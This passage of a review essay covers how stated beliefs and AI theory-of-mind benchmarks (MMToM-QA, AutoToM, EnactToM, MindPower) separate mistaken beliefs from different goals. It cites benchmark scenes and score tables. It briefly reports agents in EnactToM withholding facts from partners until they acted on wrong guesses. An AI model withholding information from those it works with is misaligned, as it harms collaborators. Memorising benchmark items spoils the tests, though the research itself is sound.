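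Newer rules pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize, so a dislike of risk should no longer affect their answers. Although such a rule rewards honesty in theory, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that people who were told how it worked gave less truthful answers than people who were not, and that the errors tended towards the middle of the scale. Most of the surveys described here ask about people's own lives, such as their jobs or health, where paying for accuracy is often impractical. The designers of these surveys rely on people having no particular reason to lie.

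### Whether stated beliefs predict behaviour better

In several direct comparisons, models that used people's stated beliefs predicted behaviour better than models that assumed people were right, which suggests that stated beliefs are not mostly noise. In a 2002 experiment by Nyarko and Schotter, pairs of people played a simple game and stated how likely they thought their opponent was to make each move. Koşar and O'Dea report that the model using these stated beliefs predicted the players' choices better than models that made other assumptions about what the players expected.

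In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) made a similar comparison for the ultimatum game, using a large representative sample of the Dutch population. They dealt with the problem Manski had described by asking the 377 proposers which offers they expected the other player to accept. The model that used the proposers' answers predicted much better than the one that assumed their beliefs were correct, both on the data used for fitting and on other data.

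Stated beliefs will also fit choices well if people adjust them to match, so a better fit is not enough to show that people were reporting what they really believed. The evidence is more convincing when stated beliefs predict something that happens later. Manski cites a study of middle-aged Americans who stated their chance of living to 75. Those who died within the next two years had given an average of 45%, compared with 65% among those who survived.

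Someone who expects to die young has less reason to save for old age, so people's beliefs about how long they will live also help explain how they respond to a change in policy. Koşar and O'Dea describe a 2021 study by de Bresser of a pension reform in the Netherlands. In that study, a model that used people's own estimates of how long they would live explained the reform's effect on retirement better than one that used official life tables.

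## How well AI systems make the distinction

Tests of whether AI systems understand people's minds differ in what information they provide. Some provide the person's goal and require the system to infer the belief, while others provide the belief and require it to infer the goal. A few provide neither, and some require the system to act on its conclusions. A test has to leave out both the goal and the belief to show whether a system can tell a mistaken belief from a different goal. For example, if the system is told that the person in the kitchen wants coffee, and the person goes left, it only has to work out that they have probably mixed up the cupboards.

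### Mark and the microwave

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing systems). It uses 134 simulated videos of people looking for things at home, with text describing the rooms and the person's actions. Half of its 600 questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. Each question offers two answers, one of which is much more likely given what has happened so far, though neither is certain.

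In one scene, Mark walks into the kitchen, opens and closes the stove and four cabinets, and is about to open the microwave. The question is whether, if he has been trying to get a salmon, he probably thinks there is one in the microwave. The correct answer is that he does. The microwave does contain a salmon, so his belief is true.

This scene would be a fair test of belief-desire confounding if the question didn't mention the salmon. Mark has already seen and left a cupcake, a plate, some wine and several other things, so he probably wants none of them. He may want salmon and correctly think it is in the microwave, or he may want an apple, which is in the fridge, and wrongly think it is in the microwave. He would open the microwave in either case. The question rules out the second explanation by naming salmon as his goal.

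Two of the benchmark's seven question types involve a false belief. One asks what the person believes, and the other asks what they want. A third type asks about the goal of someone whose belief has changed along the way. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reports how often people and systems answered correctly when they had only the text:

| | Belief, when it is true | Belief, when it is false | Goal, when the belief is true | Goal, when the belief is false | Goal, after the belief changes | All seven types |
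|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 12% | 48% | 43% | 3% | 48% |
| o3-mini | 83% | 48% | 64% | 39% | 39% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 50% | 68% | 44% | 45% | 62% |
| Bayesian planner with Llama 3.1 405B | 90% | 71% | 69% | 76% | 75% | 78% |
| people | 96% | 96% | 86% | 77% | 65% | 83% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4's 12% on false beliefs reflects a consistent error. When the two answers are opposites, the wrong answer about a false belief is that the person believes the truth. GPT-4 gave this answer for 97% of the people who were right and 88% of those who were wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so the answer was almost no evidence of whether someone was mistaken. The ratio is 1.6 for o3-mini, 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1, 3.1 for the planner and 23 for people. GPT-4 behaved much like the simpler model of the child watching Sally, in which beliefs always match the world.

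These language models date from early 2025 or before, and the best models of late 2026 are far better at tracking what people believe.

### Scoring actions with a language model

The Bayesian planner in the table first turns the video and text into a list of facts and actions, and the two answers into two hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief. For Mark, both hypotheses have salmon as the goal, but they differ on whether he thinks it is in the microwave. The planner then goes through his actions one at a time. It updates what he would believe after looking in each place, and uses a language model to score how probable his next action is under each hypothesis. It combines these scores and picks the hypothesis that makes his actions more probable, rather than asking a language model for the answer.

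The scores come from three language models. A small model has practised predicting actions in the household simulator, and the planner compares it with an untrained copy to see what the practice changed. It then applies the same change to a much larger model:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

Suppose the large model gives probability 0.4 to opening the fridge and 0.6 to opening a cabinet. If practice has raised the small model's probability of opening the fridge from 0.5 to 0.8, the large model's probability of opening the fridge rises to about 0.73 after rescaling.

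When the planner had both the video and the text, it answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images), 76.7% for the best earlier system and 93.0% for people. Without the adjustment, the planner scored 69.4%, using the same large model and Bayes' rule in the same way. Most of the difference came from questions about a goal after the belief has changed, where the adjustment raised accuracy from 21% to about 76%. Inverse planning depends on accurate likelihoods, and the language model estimated them poorly before it was adjusted to this setting.

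The training examples came from the same simulator as the test, so the comparison with GPT-4V is somewhat unfair. But the planner also scored about 80% on scenes it had not been trained on, set in places such as a medieval castle and outer space.

### A system that chooses what to leave out

The planner always includes a belief and a goal. *AutoToM* instead decides which mental variables each question needs. It uses a language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) for every step:

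1. It picks out the facts, the actions and the mental state that the question asks about.
2. It proposes a small model of the person, covering only the latest moment.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and discards the implausible ones.
4. It estimates the probabilities that link the variables, and combines them into an answer.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable, such as a goal, or takes in an earlier moment, and tries again.

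In one test story, a florist named Kavya wants to make a beautiful bouquet and sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts to arrange them. AutoToM's first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes, and it gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks they are fresh. When AutoToM adds her goal and her action, the probability rises to 0.97, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she thought were damaged. The story states Kavya's goal, as Mark's story did, so AutoToM has to infer only her belief.

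AutoToM measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when an answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. Each model gets a score of

−entropy − 0.02 × (number of hidden mental variables)

and AutoToM stops once the score reaches −0.693. Kavya's first model scores −0.733 and her second −0.195.

This rule can lead AutoToM to overlook a false belief, because it favors certainty and a model can become more certain by leaving out a rival explanation. In the kitchen example, suppose AutoToM starts with a model that includes only a goal and so assumes the person knows where everything is. After one trip to the left, that model gives tea a probability of 0.95 and scores about −0.22, so AutoToM stops. A model that allowed for swapped cupboards would give tea the more accurate probability of 0.86, but it would score only −0.44 because it is less certain and has an extra variable.

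AutoToM's results on household scenes are consistent with this concern. A version that always includes what the person sees, believes and wants answered 79.8% of the *MMToM-QA* questions correctly, compared with 75.5% for the version that chooses what to include. Across five benchmarks, however, the version that chooses averaged 80.9%, compared with 72.0% for the other, and used less computation.

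Both versions did far better than GPT-4o answering directly, which scored 44.0% on *MMToM-QA*. On belief questions, AutoToM scored 88.7% and GPT-4o 55.7%. On goal questions, AutoToM scored 62.3% and GPT-4o 32.3%.

Another of the five benchmarks, BigToM, tests two directions of inference separately. When GPT-4o reasoned forwards from what a character had perceived, it was right 96% of the time if the character's belief was true and 88.5% of the time if the belief was false. When it reasoned backwards from an action to a belief, as in the story about Kavya, these figures fell to 63.5% and 62%. AutoToM scored 73% and 78.5% on the backward questions.

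SimToM, a method that has the language model take the character's perspective before answering, scored 25% on backward questions with true beliefs and 75% on those with false beliefs. It therefore judged 75% of characters to be mistaken whether or not they were, so its answers gave no evidence of which characters were mistaken. GPT-4 made the opposite error. A benchmark with only false beliefs would have made SimToM look successful.

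### When neither the belief nor the goal is known

A few systems have to infer both beliefs and goals from behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* does this for simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places. The model compares where a pedestrian usually goes with where they have gone recently. If they have stopped visiting a favourite place, the model treats this as a sign that they think the place is closed.

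This works because the simulated pedestrians never change their tastes, so a break from habit can only come from a false belief. In a real town, someone may stop going to a cafe because they no longer like the coffee. The model also learned from examples labelled with the correct beliefs and preferences, and the paper explicitly does not claim that behaviour alone would identify them.

Circumstances can also hide a person's goal. Someone who eats at the only restaurant in a small town may not like its food. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes Alice, who eats plain food when she has little choice. The inverse-planning system gave a probability of 0.37 to the hypotheses that matched two of Alice's real preferences, Thai and Indian food, while a language model answering directly gave them 0.05. The improvement is large, but the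 system still gave most of the probability to other hypotheses.

### Keeping track of what people know

To tell a mistaken belief from a different goal, an observer often needs to know what the person could see. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task from psychology. The median score on questions about what other people perceive was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers. The best models scored above 80% overall, and most models did very well on emotions and desires. But the average fell to about 60% on a task about preferences that may differ from one's own, which an observer must be able to recognize to take an unusual goal seriously.

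By October 2026, some newer models could track almost perfectly who had seen or heard what. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, gave six models written histories of two people moving objects around a house and sending each other messages. The models had to say where each person thought each object was. Sometimes a person's belief was out of date, and sometimes the person didn't know where the object was. In a separate test, the models directed the two people through household tasks.

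| Model | Out-of-date beliefs identified | Ignorance identified | Household tasks completed | Completed when told the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 100% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 48% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40% | 46% | 55% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7% | 73% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9% | 52% | 12.5% | 20% |

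Claude Opus 5.5 completed nearly all the tasks although it misjudged a third of the out-of-date beliefs, so a model can succeed at a task without fully knowing what everyone believes. Knowing those beliefs is not enough either. When told what a person believed and wanted, five of the six models correctly predicted every time where that person would go to fetch an object, and Qwen3.5-9B made only two mistakes in 218. Yet Qwen3.5-9B completed hardly any tasks, and often spent its time exploring without giving anyone a job.

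The models predicted where a person would go almost perfectly, which is encouraging for inverse planning because it depends on such predictions. But the study always gave the models the person's goal, so it did not test whether they could infer both the belief and the goal from an action.

Yin and colleagues also asked the models to schedule meetings for people who knew different things about one another's calendars. Each plan had to be the best one given what a particular person knew. In 466 of 485 cases, the plan that was best given the true calendars was also best given that person's information, so a model could score 96% without considering the person's beliefs. In the other 19 cases, the plan that was best given the true calendars was wrong. Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two smallest models got none.

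### Acting on what someone believes or wants

In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built 390 scenes in which someone has a false belief and 200 in which someone has an unstated goal, and tested simulated robots on about a fifth of them. In one scene, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves. David moves it to the refrigerator. Alice then comes back and walks around. The robot should infer that she is looking for the apple and bring it to her.

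Across both kinds of scene combined, GPT-4o reproduced 2.9% of the expected actions and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.5%. A smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the other scenes reached 15.4%, and people reached 26.3%. Even people scored low, probably because sensible plans lose marks when they differ from the expected one. People did best on both kinds of scene, though some models matched or beat them when the characters talked about what was happening.

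A robot can also pass the false-belief scenes without recognising a false belief. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system can misread the start of a scene and still give the right answer if it finds out where the object ended up. The rule "bring the person whatever somebody else moved" would often work. It would fail if Alice had come back to look for David, but the expected answer assumes that she wants the apple.

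In Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, several AI agents share a simulated house. Each has private information and can send only a few messages. After each task, the researchers ask the agents what the others know. They ran every task three times, and on the harder set none of the seven models completed any task all three times. Average success per attempt was:

| Model | Standard set: questions about beliefs | Standard set: tasks | Hard set: questions about beliefs | Hard set: tasks |
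|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 27.5% | 39.2% | 63.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini-Flash | 27.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| o3 | 34.2% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 44.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21.7% | 10.8% | 31.7% | 3.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 36.7% | 8.3% |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often say what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. The hard set supports this, but on the standard set both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. The researchers also built the hard set largely from examples of tasks that models such as GPT-5.4 had failed, so low scores there are partly by design. (The last three models in the table had some incomplete runs, which counted as failures.)

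The researchers examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven of them, an agent withheld a fact until its partner had acted on a wrong guess. The researchers had checked beforehand that agents could complete each task when they shared all their information. In half of the tasks, agents also have private goals, but the questions at the end are only about what the other agents know, not what they want.

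Gaps between belief and action also matter when the observer is watching an AI system. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analysed 3,194 moves by the language model gpt-oss-20b in a simple grid. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, but moved that way anyway. An observer using inverse planning would infer either that the model thought the way was clear or that it wanted to hit the wall. The model's report counts against the first explanation, and its assigned task makes the second implausible. More likely, it failed to act on what it knew.

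### Asking, correcting or going along

An assistant can ask for clarification when a request could reflect either a mistake or an unusual wish. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a robot that asks a cook a question only if the expected information is worth the interruption. In their example, someone says they want a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The robot rates pasta as more likely than rice. It is uncertain about what the cook wants, but nothing in the example suggests that the cook has a mistaken belief.

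Benchmarks can also discourage questions. One score in *MindPower* gives a point if the robot's actions are helpful "rather than simply asking questions". A robot that asked Alice what she was looking for could lose that point, although asking might be best if she could be looking for either the apple or David.

There is less evidence about which explanation assistants assume by default. In the coding conversations described earlier, they seldom adapted to faulty instructions, which suggests that they usually take a request at face value. But that finding covers only requests that were incomplete or incorrect. Researchers would also need to measure how often assistants question or overrule users who meant exactly what they said, since an assistant that questioned every request would still do well on the faulty ones.

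The robots in *MindPower* had a different default, which was to rely on what people usually do in a setting and overlook what the person was doing. In a kitchen, a robot might predict that someone was going to clean the kitchenware when they were searching for something that another person had taken.

### What invented scenes give away

Unlike the food-truck study, tests with invented scenes can check whether an inference is correct, because researchers choose each character's belief and goal. But the scenes usually give away much of the answer. The story about Kavya says that she sees the roses and that the monkey damages them "unbeknownst to her", so the reader need not work out what she could perceive. Most questions list two to four answers, always including the right one, whereas a real observer may never think of the correct explanation. Scenes written from a template can also reveal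 that somebody is mistaken, because they follow the same plot, in which one character leaves, another moves something and the first comes back. A system that recognises this pattern need not consider whether the person wants something else.

### A test with matched pairs

None of these benchmarks pairs a person who acts on a false belief with one who does the same thing because of a different goal, and then adds, step by step, the evidence that tells them apart. The informed tea drinker and the mistaken coffee drinker could be one such pair. The system would learn the priors from the kitchen example in advance, along with how often people slip.

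| What the system sees | Correct odds of an informed tea drinker to a mistaken coffee drinker |
|---|---|
| the person goes left | 9 to 1 |
| they go left again, after someone stopped them from seeing inside | 9 to 1 |
| they see the tea and close the door | about 1 to 2 |
| or they see the tea and take it | 171 to 1 |

The first two steps are the same for both people, so a system should give the same answers for both. If its answers differ, something in the wording has revealed which case it is. If it is certain after the first trip, its answer shows which explanation it assumes by default. If the second trip changes its odds, it has treated a repeated action as new evidence. If the closed door doesn't change them, it has missed the evidence that separates the two explanations. Changing the share of people who have the cupboards swapped would show whether it takes the prior into account.

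At each step, the system could also choose to pour tea, mention where the coffee is, ask a question or do nothing. The same design would work for two programmers who ask an assistant to reinstall a package, one because they think it is missing and the other because they want a clean copy. The assistant would first see only the request, then find that the package is already installed, and finally see a message in which the programmer either says they knew this or is surprised to hear it. A good assistant would start treating the two programmers differently only when that message arrived.
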